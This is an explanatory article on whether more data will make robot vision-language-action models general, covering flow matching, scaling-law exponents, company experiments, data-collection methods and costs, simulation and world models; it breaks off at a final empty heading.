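*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a fairly typical VLA that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in July. The VLA joins two networks. The larger is a vision-language model that had learned to answer questions about pictures before Xiaomi used it for robots. The smaller is an action network that produces movements. In the middle-sized version, the vision-language model has about 4.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the action network has about 0.6 billion.

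Suppose someone asks the robot to put a shoe on a rack. It then repeats this cycle until the job is done:

1. The cameras take pictures. Software divides them into patches and converts each patch, and each word or part of a word in the instruction, into a list of numbers.
2. The vision-language network processes these lists together, layer by layer, and relates what is in the pictures to what the instruction asks for.
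3. The action network reads the larger network's intermediate results, along with the robot's state, meaning the current positions of its joints and grippers.
4. Starting from random numbers, the action network produces an action chunk, a short run of movement commands, in five passes.
5. The arm carries out the commands.

Each arm command gives the gripper's next position and angle relative to where it is now, so "five centimetres forward" is the same command for a long arm and a short one. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, LingBot-VLA, which outputs commands in chunks of 50.

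The action network starts from random numbers because there is usually more than one good way to make a movement. Suppose half the recordings show people reaching around a vase on the left and half on the right. A network that learned to output the single movement with the smallest average squared error would aim between the two routes and hit the vase. Both models therefore use flow matching, a method that lets the network produce either route.

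For each training example, the computer takes a recorded chunk a and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The fraction τ is a random number between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. The network receives x and τ, along with o, which stands for the pictures, the instruction and the robot's state. It has to predict the change that leads in a straight line from the noise to the recording, which is a − ε. The training loss is

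L(θ) = E[ ‖v_θ(x, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖² ]

v_θ(x, τ, o) is the network's prediction, and θ stands for its parameters. The bars and the square mean squaring the difference for each number in the chunk and adding up the results. E is the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ. Training adjusts θ to make L as small as possible.

Suppose a chunk has a single number, the recorded movement is 4 centimetres forward and the noise is −1. At τ = 0.2, the mixture is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0, so the network receives 0 and should predict the change from noise to movement, 4 − (−1) = 5. When the trained robot is at work, the right movement isn't known in advance, so the network starts from fresh noise, predicts the change, adds a fifth of it and predicts again from the result. If it starts at −1 and predicts 5 every time, five passes take the number through 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 4. In the vase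 example, the first predictions point between the two routes, but once the half-formed chunk leans left, the later predictions follow the recordings that went left.

Xiaomi's engineers also had the vision-language network draft movements of its own, which sped up training. When they fed these drafts to the action network, it performed worse. They suspect it was copying the drafts instead of using the pictures.

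Training has two stages. Xiaomi's pre-training used recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers, and another AI model captioned each clip with what had changed in the scene. Post-training used about 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly from robots, to adapt the network to robot bodies and to instructions in everyday language. Scaling experiments usually vary the pre-training and measure the result after post-training.

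### How to read a power law

Researchers usually describe the benefit of more data with a power law. For a robot's failure rate, it has the form

failure rate = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the amount of data, A is a constant that sets the scale, and E is the share of failures that no amount of data would remove. The exponent α determines how much each doubling of the data is worth. If E is zero and α is 1, twice the data halves the failures. If α is 0.3, twice the data removes only about 19% of them, and halving them takes ten times as much. Papers often print the exponent with a minus sign, because errors fall as data grows.

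*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or computing power, and fitted a curve to each one with at least three data points. The exponent for data averaged 0.276 over 131 such experiments. It was 0.389 for tasks the robot had trained on and 0.155 for new ones. The table shows what these averages would mean if E were zero, the optimistic case.

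| Tasks | Exponent | Failures removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.389 | 24% | 6 times as much | 370 times |
| All | 0.276 | 17% | 12 times | 4,200 times |
| New | 0.155 | 10% | 88 times | 2.8 million times |

The exact figures aren't very reliable. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can closely fit almost any three data points that follow a curve of the right shape, and many of the experiments had no more than three. The typical experiment increased the data only tenfold. Sartor and Thompson also analysed only exponents between 0 and 1, which left out 13% of the experiments, including any in which more data made the robot worse. When they kept only the curves that fitted well, the exponent for new tasks rose to 0.215, so halving the failures would take 25 times the data instead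 of 88 times. That is still about four times as much as for familiar tasks.

They also found that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but this comparison is loose because the robot exponents describe failed tasks and the language exponents describe errors in predicting the next word.

The variety of the data also matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments from 2024 in which Lin and colleagues trained policies on one task at a time, using recordings from handheld grippers, and tested them in new places with new objects. Performance followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Adding demonstrations in places already covered eventually stopped helping. Sartor and Thompson give the exponents as 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the shortfall in performance took about two to five times as many places or objects.

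This is relevant to the six million combinations of action, object, state and setting in the housework example. In these experiments, recording in a hundred kitchens helped the policies work in a new one, so they must have learned something that kitchens have in common. But each policy learned only one task, so the result applies to new places and objects and doesn't show that a robot trained on many tasks will manage a new task.

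### Experiments with thousands of hours

Xiaomi pre-trained its released model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, but limited computing power kept its controlled comparison to about 20,000 hours. It pre-trained copies of the 5-billion-parameter version on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of those 20,000 hours, then gave each copy the same post-training. The robots' test jobs were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. All four had appeared in post-training, but the rooms and objects were new.

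| Pre-training on recorded movements | Success over the four jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours raised the success rate more than the next 17,500. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, failures fell from 47% to 25%, or by about a fifth with each doubling of the data (a power-law exponent of about 0.3), and the last doubling fits that rate. If this continued, 100,000 hours would bring success to about 85%, but 99% would take nearly a billion hours. These projections extend far beyond the data, which cover only four jobs. The overall rise from 26% to 75% is much too large to be chance, but the gain from the last doubling may be partly luck. Even with 100 attempts per model, chance alone typically moves a success rate near 70% by four or five percentage points.

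The engineers also varied the model's size while keeping the data at 20,000 hours. Data mattered more than size for predicting movements in recordings that the model had not seen, but this is less clear on real robots. The success rate was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. The first doubling in size added 14 percentage points, while the last doubling of data added six. Larger versions also start from a more capable vision-language model, so some of the gain may come from understanding the picture or the instruction better.

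Model size seems to matter more as the data grows. In November 2025, the American start-up Generalist AI published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which describes training on 270,000 hours of recordings, more than 13 times what Xiaomi used in its comparison. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving with more data. A company that tested only small models might conclude that more data had stopped helping, when its models were too small to use it.

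Generalist AI also post-trained models on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food, after different amounts of pre-training. More pre-training reduced the error in predicting the next movement on all 16. The company fitted a power law to this trend and uses it to estimate how much more data a customer's task would need. Success on real robots also rose with more pre-training, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. The models in these tests had only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task itself. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, needed more than 550 hours of such recordings as well as the full pre-training.

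For LingBot-VLA, Wu and colleagues increased pre-training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, all from teleoperated two-armed robots. On 25 tasks, success and partial progress rose on each of three robot types, with no sign of levelling off. But on a larger set of 100 tasks, the final model's success rate was only 17%, averaged over four robot types with 15 attempts at each task. The next best model, π0.5, scored 13%. Success was this low even though every model had trained on 130 demonstrations of each task. On one robot type, LingBot-VLA succeeded every time at one task and never at dozens of others.

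Xiaomi's robots and LingBot-VLA were both pre-trained on about 20,000 hours of data, but Xiaomi's scored 75% in rooms they had never seen, while LingBot-VLA scored 17% on tasks it had practised. The choice of tasks can therefore affect a success rate more than a large increase in data.

More data for a single job can also stop helping. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160. The researchers explain that the remaining failures began in situations the demonstrators never got into, so a person has to step in when the robot goes wrong and record the correction.

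### Predicting movements and finishing tasks

Many of the smoothest scaling curves plot prediction error. Researchers show the model a recorded human demonstration it did not train on and measure how far its predicted movement is from the person's. This is easy to do because no robot has to move, and it measures even small differences precisely.

Lower prediction error often goes with more success, as it did at Xiaomi and Generalist AI, but not always. A model that goes around a vase on the right gets a bad score if the person in the recording went left. A centimetre of error also counts the same whether the hand is in open air or about to insert a plug. When tested on a recording, the model starts each prediction from the person's position, while a real robot has to continue from wherever its last mistake left it. *Physical AI* concludes that researchers have not yet established a dependable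 link between prediction error and success on a running robot.

Steady improvement in each movement can produce uneven improvement in finished tasks. Suppose a robot must get all 20 steps of a task right. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. For a task with many more steps, success can stay near zero through several improvements and then rise quickly. In 18 of the 275 data experiments that Sartor and Thompson examined, success was zero with the least data and rose above zero only with more. So a robot may be improving even if its success rate stays low, but it may still be far from useful even as its prediction error falls.

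*IronMind* (2026), about a model for humanoid hands, reports that prediction error fell steadily as pre-training data grew from 250 to 10,000 hours. The model's predicted hand paths also advanced three times as far towards their targets. But no robot carried out these predictions, so they don't show how many more objects the humanoid would have picked up.

Generalist AI compared models pre-trained on data collections from different suppliers. Some models had a fairly high average error but concentrated their guesses on movements that people actually make. The company thinks these can be better starting points for reinforcement learning than models with a lower error, presumably because they retain several ways of doing the task. It also concluded that the quality and diversity of recordings mattered more than their volume.

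### New places and new tasks

Premise 2 requires more than better scores on familiar tasks, and the most direct test of it so far comes from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. Its model predicts what the scene should look like after the next movements, and a second network works out which movements would produce that scene. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the AgiBot Research Team increased the training data from 300 to 30,000 hours and tested each version of the model on 100 tasks on real robots. The rooms, lighting and objects were new, and the models got no extra training for any of the tasks.

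With more data, success rose from 17.1% to 44.1% on one robot type and from 13.4% to 31.1% on another. Of the 20 groups of skills, 19 improved on the first robot and 18 on the second, so more data does bring some breadth, not just large gains on a few easy tasks.

But a hundred times more data removed only a third of the first robot's failures. Fitting a power law to the two results gives an exponent of about 0.09, much lower than Xiaomi's 0.3. The amount of data needed to reach 90% success depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which two results can't determine. If the power law continued, it would take about 500 million times more data, which is infeasible. But success rates often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A standard S-shaped curve through the same two results reaches 90% with about 4,000 times more data, or 130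 million hours, which is still enormous but at least conceivable to collect.

The AgiBot researchers found a strong correlation (0.80) between how well the data covered a skill and how often the robot succeeded at it. This supports the sceptics of extrapolation, because if a robot had learned general principles of handling objects, its success at pouring should depend less on how many people had recorded pouring. But the second robot type improved by 17.7 percentage points even though less than 2% of the data came from it. The researchers take this as a sign that it learned from recordings of other robots.

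The RoboCasa365 test suite measures, in simulation, how well a policy can recombine what it knows. It contains basic kitchen actions, longer chores that appear in the training data and longer chores that do not. Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80% of the basic actions, 57% of the familiar chores and 32% of the new ones. The best earlier result on the new chores was less than half as high, and π0.5 managed about 1%. Xiaomi's model also differs from the others in design, so its larger pre-training can't explain the whole gain. But the ability to combine known actions in new ways, which hardly existed in earlier models, has clearly improved.

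Results on another simulated suite, RoboDojo, are worse. *Beyond Data Scaling* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the RoboDojo leaderboard of 24 August 2026. Xiaomi's model succeeded 28% of the time in the standard version of the generalisation tests and 6% when the suite randomised the scenes. The highest-ranked policy succeeded in only about 19% of attempts across the whole suite.

Pre-training also reduces the data needed to teach a robot new tasks, and this may be its most useful effect. *Physical AI* cites a study in which a pre-trained model needed three to five times less data on a task to match a policy trained on that task alone, and its advantage grew when conditions differed from training. Xiaomi taught its released model four new jobs, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, with an average of less than ten hours of recordings per job. The model succeeded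 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5 trained on the same recordings.

The most striking result of this kind is in Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026). The company put a single 3-to-12-second recording of a task into the model's short-term memory, without changing its parameters. Over ten tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. Nobody had designed the model to learn this way. Ten small parameter updates, using five minutes of recordings per task, raised the success rate to 83%. The model's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pre-training.

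The tasks were short and simple, and the company gives no results for one-shot learning at different amounts of pre-training, so it is hard to say how fast the ability grows. The result still weakens the assumption that engineers must record every combination of action and object beforehand. A robot that could learn each step of a job from five minutes of examples might be useful even if it could do very little on its first day. In the older comparison, Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports average success of 99% on chosen tasks in April 2026, against 64% for GEN-0, after the data had grown to over half a million hours. But the company had also added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from data.

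### When extra recordings hurt

The strongest evidence against simply adding data is a controlled experiment from February 2026. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues pre-trained the same VLA on four data mixtures, each adding one source to the previous mixture. The first contained selected parts of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many laboratories. They then gave each model a few demonstrations of the test tasks and measured its success on two simulated suites, LIBERO and RoboCasa.

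| Pre-training data | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Public collection | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Adding other real robots | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| Adding simulated robots | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Adding recordings in the form of joint angles | 75.1% | 50.0% |

Every mixture was better than no pre-training, but the smallest was the best. On RoboCasa's doors and drawers, success fell from 72.3% with the public collection to 62.3% with everything. Researchers call this negative transfer, when training on one thing makes a model worse at another. (The LIBERO figures are for models whose vision-language network stayed fixed while they learned the test tasks. When that network could change too, the public collection was still the best, but by a smaller margin.) In tests on a real arm, where the operator did not know which model was running, all four mixtures again beat no pre-training.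 Adding simulated robots lowered the scores on at least three of the four tasks.

One possible physical cause is that two robots may need different movements for the same picture and instruction, and a network that can't tell the robots apart learns a compromise. The form of the commands makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues wrote commands as movements in the room's coordinates, pre-training slightly lowered success on LIBERO, but when they wrote them relative to the robot's gripper, pre-training raised it by about 2.5 percentage points. This makes sense, because "forward from the gripper" means the same for robots that stand in different places, unlike "towards the north wall".

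Another likely cause is dilution. At the reported training length, the model processed about 61 million examples from a mixture of about 180 million. Each new source therefore took training time away from the public collection, which includes many recordings from the type of arm used in the tests. A larger model with longer training might have lost less. This one had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and Generalist AI's results suggest that capacity may already be a problem at that size.

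These explanations would also account for why AgiBot's rarer robot seems to have benefited from other robots' data in a much larger training run. But data from the robot the model will control is still the most valuable. Wu and colleagues found that a rival model, GR00T N1.6, did two to four times better on one robot than on the other three, which they attributed to the large amount of data from that robot in the model's pre-training. The value of an hour of data therefore depends on which robot it came from and which robot the model will control, so a company that reports only its total hours leaves out much of what matters.

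### Code or data

Roboticists disagree about how much of this should be left to data. At the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether data would solve robotics. The moderator, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether the future of robotics would be written in code or in data. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, presents the arguments, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes the debate.

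Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued for data. She said the equations of physics work well in controlled surroundings, but their assumptions fail elsewhere, and nobody can derive laundry folding from first principles. Her group records people cooking, including where they look and how hard their fingertips press, partly to capture rare events that a programmer would miss. Russ Tedrake, also at MIT, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand. Both pointed out that people built working ships and engines long before they understood the science behind them.

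Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling was concerned about safety, because a system without a model may suddenly fail and nobody will know why. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly, so more data without an underlying structure could produce brittle robots. Park thought that known principles of motion and force should guide which data people collect and how they interpret it. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine models with data, since robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

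The two sides are closer than the question suggests. Tedrake said that robotics will probably need both approaches, and that it is still unsettled which should lead, and when. Goldberg takes a similar position in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), arguing that conventional engineering can help supply the missing data.

They mainly disagree about whether networks will discover useful structure from recordings at an affordable price, or whether people should build it in. Some later results favour the data side. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, GEN-1.5 also swept the block in with a banana. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it in. Nobody had written a rule for this, and it was not in the demonstrations or, as far as the company knows, in the pre-training data. But the drop from 28% to 6% on RoboDojo's randomised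 scenes is the kind of brittleness Billard warned about, in a model with over 100,000 hours of pre-training.

Learned systems also contain more engineering than the word "data" suggests. Wang and colleagues chose to express movements relative to the gripper, and this geometric choice determined whether pre-training helped or hurt on one of their test suites. *Beyond Data Scaling* has a simpler example. A joint at 179 degrees is only 2 degrees from one at −179, but an ordinary training loss treats the difference as 358. The researchers corrected the loss instead of leaving the network to learn this from examples.

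Their experiments also give a rough idea of how much data better training can replace. They protected part of the vision-language network from change, trained it with several action networks at once, and shared commands between robots only where the commands had the same meaning. On RoboTwin 2.0, a suite of simulated two-armed tasks, this raised the success rate from 61.7% to 80.5% when the models had 50 demonstrations per task. With another 500 demonstrations per task, the ordinary model reached 88.2% and the improved one 92.5%, so the advantage shrank from about 19 percentage points to about 4. Better training helped most when demonstrations were scarce, as they still are for most jobs people do with their hands.

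## Where the physical experience could come from

Premise 3 of the extrapolation argument is that somebody can supply enough data at an affordable price. Demonstrations are still scarce, so this premise depends on finding more ways to record or generate physical experience.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known doubt about this comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), a short article published in *Science Robotics* in August. It compared the data behind vision-language models with the data available for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything one of those models trains on. The largest set of teleoperated recordings reported at the time was about one year long and had taken a little less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on would take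 100,000 years.

The larger number is easy to check roughly. The biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each worth three quarters of a word, and a reader gets through 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ (250 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 86,000 years.

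GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or only 1,700 years of data by the same calculation. It could already learn simple tasks from a few examples in 2020, so language models became interesting long before they had 100,000 years of data.

The estimate also assumes that an hour of robot data is as useful for training as an hour of reading, and nobody knows how the two actually compare. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words on any subject, while an hour of folding towels mostly repeats the same few movements. On the other hand, most vision-language-action models start from a network already trained on all that text, so they don't need robot data to learn what a towel is.

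The assumption that data collection would continue at its old pace has held up worst. In early 2025, robot companies mostly talked about 10,000 hours of data, and some now ask for 10 million, according to the head of a Chinese data supplier quoted in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张, 2026). Nvidia has a million hours of human activity data and released a tenth of it in November, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026). *具身智能，变天了* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of robot training data in the year to about August 2026. It also gives a common industry guess that a robot equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, needs about 100 million hours.

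| Amount of data | Hours | Years of continuous activity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot data set in Goldberg's comparison | about 8,800 | 1 |
| Xiaomi's hand-held gripper recordings | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist AI's recordings, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia's full collection of human activity | 1 million | 114 |
| OpenAI's reported purchases | about 10 million | 1,140 |
| Industry guess for a robot GPT-3.5 | 100 million | 11,400 |
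| Goldberg's gap | 877 million | 100,000 |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, since only the first consists of robots' own movements. The last row is also not a reliable target. Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI* reports that experts quoted by CNN expect robots to need billions of hours, and none of these guesses is based on a measured curve that extends that far.

### Teleoperation and hand-held grippers

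Teleoperation produces the most directly usable recordings, because the robot itself made every recorded movement. The recordings can also include touch. The RH20T collection holds more than 110,000 robot sequences with force, sound and touch readings, for jobs such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables, according to Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

The drawback is that each recorded hour takes an hour of an operator's time and an hour of a robot's. Some companies run warehouses in Eastern Europe where teams steer robots with joysticks, which Jacobs calls "arm farms" in *AI has read everything on the internet*. Even so, Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that the largest openly available set of robot demonstrations has only 3,500 hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording 16 hours a day would collect 58 million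 hours a year and close Goldberg's gap in 15 years. It would need at least 20,000 operators, who would cost about $1.2 billion a year at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, not counting the cost of the robots. A large carmaker could afford that, but many of the recordings would be nearly identical unless the robots kept moving to new places.

A hand-held gripper makes it much easier to collect data in new places, because nobody has to bring a robot. A person does the task while holding a copy of a robot's gripper, and cameras and tracking record the view from the gripper, its path and when it closes. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours this way in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. Captioning the whole collection with an AI model took about two weeks.

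These recordings don't include the rest of the robot, so they don't show whether its elbow would have hit the cupboard or how far its motors would have lagged behind the person's wrist. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* therefore added more than 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots in the second stage of training, roughly one robot hour for every 14 gripper hours. Other companies use gloves or exoskeletons that force the wearer to move like a robot, so less correction is needed afterwards.

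### Video of people

The cheapest recordings come from cameras worn on people's heads. In August 2026 the humanoid maker Figure made public an app that pays people to film themselves working. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that the company first tried to buy such data, but no vendor could supply the volume, variety and quality it needed. Every 1,000 hours in the Index collection cover 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that such variety is more useful than extra hours in familiar places.

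People were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, reaching 877 million hours would take about 56 years. Figure plans to grow a hundredfold, which would cut this to less than seven months. But Figure removes poor, fraudulent and near-duplicate clips after they are uploaded, so the usable total grows more slowly.

Price estimates vary a lot. Workers in Los Angeles earn about $80 for two usable hours of footage, according to Jacobs in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores*. An unnamed expert in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimates that in China, filming costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing the footage for training costs another 500 to 700, for a total of about $100 an hour. At that price, the 100 million hours of the industry guess would cost $10 billion, and Goldberg's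 877 million hours would cost $88 billion. The richest technology companies could afford the smaller sum, but probably not the larger one unless preparation becomes much cheaper.

General AI laboratories may be the customers who can pay. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports a claim by the data seller Memories.ai that three of the top five frontier laboratories buy from it, though the company would not name them. Its contributors recorded more than a million hours in one month, and it hopes to pass 10 million by March 2027. The company's claim and Nomura's figure for OpenAI both come from outside the laboratories, so the amounts are uncertain, but they are consistent with the rise in orders that Chinese suppliers describe.

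### What gets lost between a hand and a gripper

A video of someone opening a jar contains no robot commands, so engineers often have to construct them. Software estimates where the person's wrist and finger joints were in each frame, then searches for joint angles that would put the robot's fingers in the same places. Roboticists call this retargeting. The embodiment gap is all the information that is lost or becomes wrong when human motion is converted into robot commands.

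In a video of a person opening a jar, the jar covers half the fingers, and the software has to guess where they are. Nvidia reduces this problem by recording head and hand positions along with the video. Some movements also have no equivalent on a robot, because a human hand can move in more than 20 independent ways and a simple gripper in only one. The gripper can't roll a pen the way a person does between their fingertips, for example. Video also doesn't record force. Fingers on a lid look much the same whether they press lightly or hard, so a robot that copies only their path may slip or crack the glass.

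The recording still shows the order of the steps, where to take hold and what the finished job looks like. How much a robot can learn from this seems to depend on what else its model has learned. Physical Intelligence, the maker of π0.5, pre-trained models on different amounts of robot data, then fine-tuned them on data that included human video. Models with little or no robot pre-training represented human and robot examples quite differently, while those pre-trained on a large and varied set of robot data represented them similarly, even though the human video was the same. So human video may work better as an addition to robot data than as a replacement for it. Rick Zhuang, Nvidia's product director for the Cosmos models, similarly told Shao that human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation.

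Engineers can also multiply the footage. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) reports that one group turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours in a robot's format. The extra hours are presumably less useful than newly recorded ones, since they all derive from the same 1,900 hours of human work.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

The largest published test of human video on a whole humanoid took place in September 2026. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, without collecting any data there first.

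Figure set the rules for the robots' three jobs beforehand, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. They had to fold each towel in at most three minutes, with its four corners within an inch of each other. To make a bed, they had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth. Almost finished jobs counted as failures, as did attempts in which a person stepped in for safety. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

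For comparison, Figure trained a second policy with the same network design, settings and recordings of the three jobs. It started from random numbers, while Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index. In tests where the evaluators didn't know which policy was running, the second policy succeeded in about 9% of attempts. The difference between the two policies is far too large to be chance, and because only the pre-training differed, it measures the effect of pre-training on human behaviour.

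However, the experiment compared Index only with no pre-training, which is a weak baseline. Most robot models, including Figure's previous one, start from a vision-language model that already recognises beds and towels. The experiment doesn't show whether Index would beat that starting point, or how it compares with the same number of hours from hand-held grippers or robots.

Figure had already collected training data for all three jobs in other places, so the trial is evidence about how the robot handles new homes and objects, but not about how it handles new tasks. The company says that none of the three jobs made up more than 1.90% of Index, but that is still a lot of practice. At 43,200 hours of uploads a day, 1.90% of one month's uploads would be about 25,000 hours before filtering.

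Even with these limits, the result answers one part of Goldberg's argument, that noise and imprecision made internet videos unreliable for robot learning. Figure's contributors film for this purpose and from the worker's own viewpoint, which makes their movements easier to recover than those in an old cooking video. Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate of an earlier Figure policy using half as much data to adapt to the job, although the earlier policy had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

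Figure also pre-trained four models on different amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. The error in predicting movements fell with each doubling, so regularly that the error of the largest run could be extrapolated almost exactly from the smaller ones. But the curve again measures only prediction error, so it doesn't show how many more beds the robots would have made.

### Simulation, for walking and for handling

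A simulator can produce experience much faster than people can record it, and without breaking anything. For walking, this has largely worked. Engineers let thousands of digital copies of the robot practise at once, with a reward for moving at the right speed without falling. They vary the friction of the floor, the weight of the limbs and the delay in the motors, so that the real robot is one more variation. Figure used this method in 2025 to train its robots to walk. *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's later controller for the whole body, which was trained with simulated practice and more than 1,000 hours of human motion and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

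Walking suits simulation because the main thing to model is the robot itself, which its builder can measure. Walking also tolerates errors in the simulated floor. Ordinary walking needs a friction coefficient (the ratio of sideways grip to pressing force) of only about 0.2, while most dry floors provide 0.5 or more, so a simulator can be badly wrong about the floor's friction and the robot will still stay upright.

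Handling objects leaves less room for error. Suppose two fingers each press on a glass of mass m with force F, and the friction coefficient is μ. Friction can hold the glass up only if

2μF ≥ mg,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-gram glass, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons if μ is 0.5, but more than 7 if the glass is wet and μ is 0.2. A robot that learned to press with 4 newtons in a simulator full of dry glasses will drop the wet one. Pressing harder every time is no solution, because some things are soft or fragile. Friction is also only one of the quantities that matter. Goldberg lists tiny deformations and shifting contacts between edges, which are hard both to measure and to model, and notes that less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

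Enough variation can sometimes overcome this for a single object. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, it managed the hardest scrambles about 20% of the time. Training one hand to handle one object therefore took more than a tenth of Goldberg's gap. For a household simulator, someone would have to build believable versions of towels, bin bags, wet sponges and thousands of other things.

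Recent results for handling are mixed. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, adding simulated robots to the training data lowered a real arm's scores on most tasks, although dilution may have been part of the cause. Some investors still back simulation. Exame's *Figure paga pessoas para dobrar roupa e lavar louça* (2026) reports that the start-up Antioch raised $32 million shortly after Figure launched Index. Antioch argued that most robot companies can't afford to collect data on Figure's scale, which may be true but doesn't make simulated friction more accurate.

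### World models

Instead of writing the physics by hand, engineers can also train a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will change after a given movement. It can learn from failures as well as successes, since a recording of a dropped cup shows what happens when a gripper opens too early. A policy trained to imitate the same recording would learn to repeat the mistake.

In October 2026, researchers at Meta and Canadian universities published *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026), which gives the first scaling law for such models trained on data from many kinds of real robots. They used 23 public collections, with 6,692 hours of recorded movement from 12 types of robot. A separate, fixed network first condenses each camera image into a grid of numbers describing what is in it. The world model then predicts the next grid, rather than every pixel, from the recent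 grids, the robot's joint positions and the planned movement. It can predict several steps ahead by feeding its predictions back in.

A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the finished job. The software tries many movement sequences in the world model, keeps those whose predicted endings look most like the picture, and searches for better versions of them. Nobody has to train a policy for the task.

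The researchers trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and fitted this curve to the prediction error:

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the computing power used in training, E is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The exponent changes as C grows, whereas in an ordinary power law it is fixed. The curve predicted the error of models much larger than those used to fit it.

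This scaling study also connects prediction error with task completion, which many others don't. In simulated kitchens, success at reaching and pushing objects rose predictably with computing power, and models with lower prediction error did better. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. On a real arm, success at grasping, lifting and placing objects also rose with model size.

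The recordings total only about nine months, so larger models can still get more out of existing data, which weakens the case for treating hours of recording as the only shortage. But a world model can't supply information missing from its recordings. This one works from images and joint positions, so it has no direct information about how hard the fingers press. The real-world tasks were also basic, and it is easier to provide a picture of the finished job for a block on a plate than for a kitchen that hasn't been cleaned yet.

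### Robots at work

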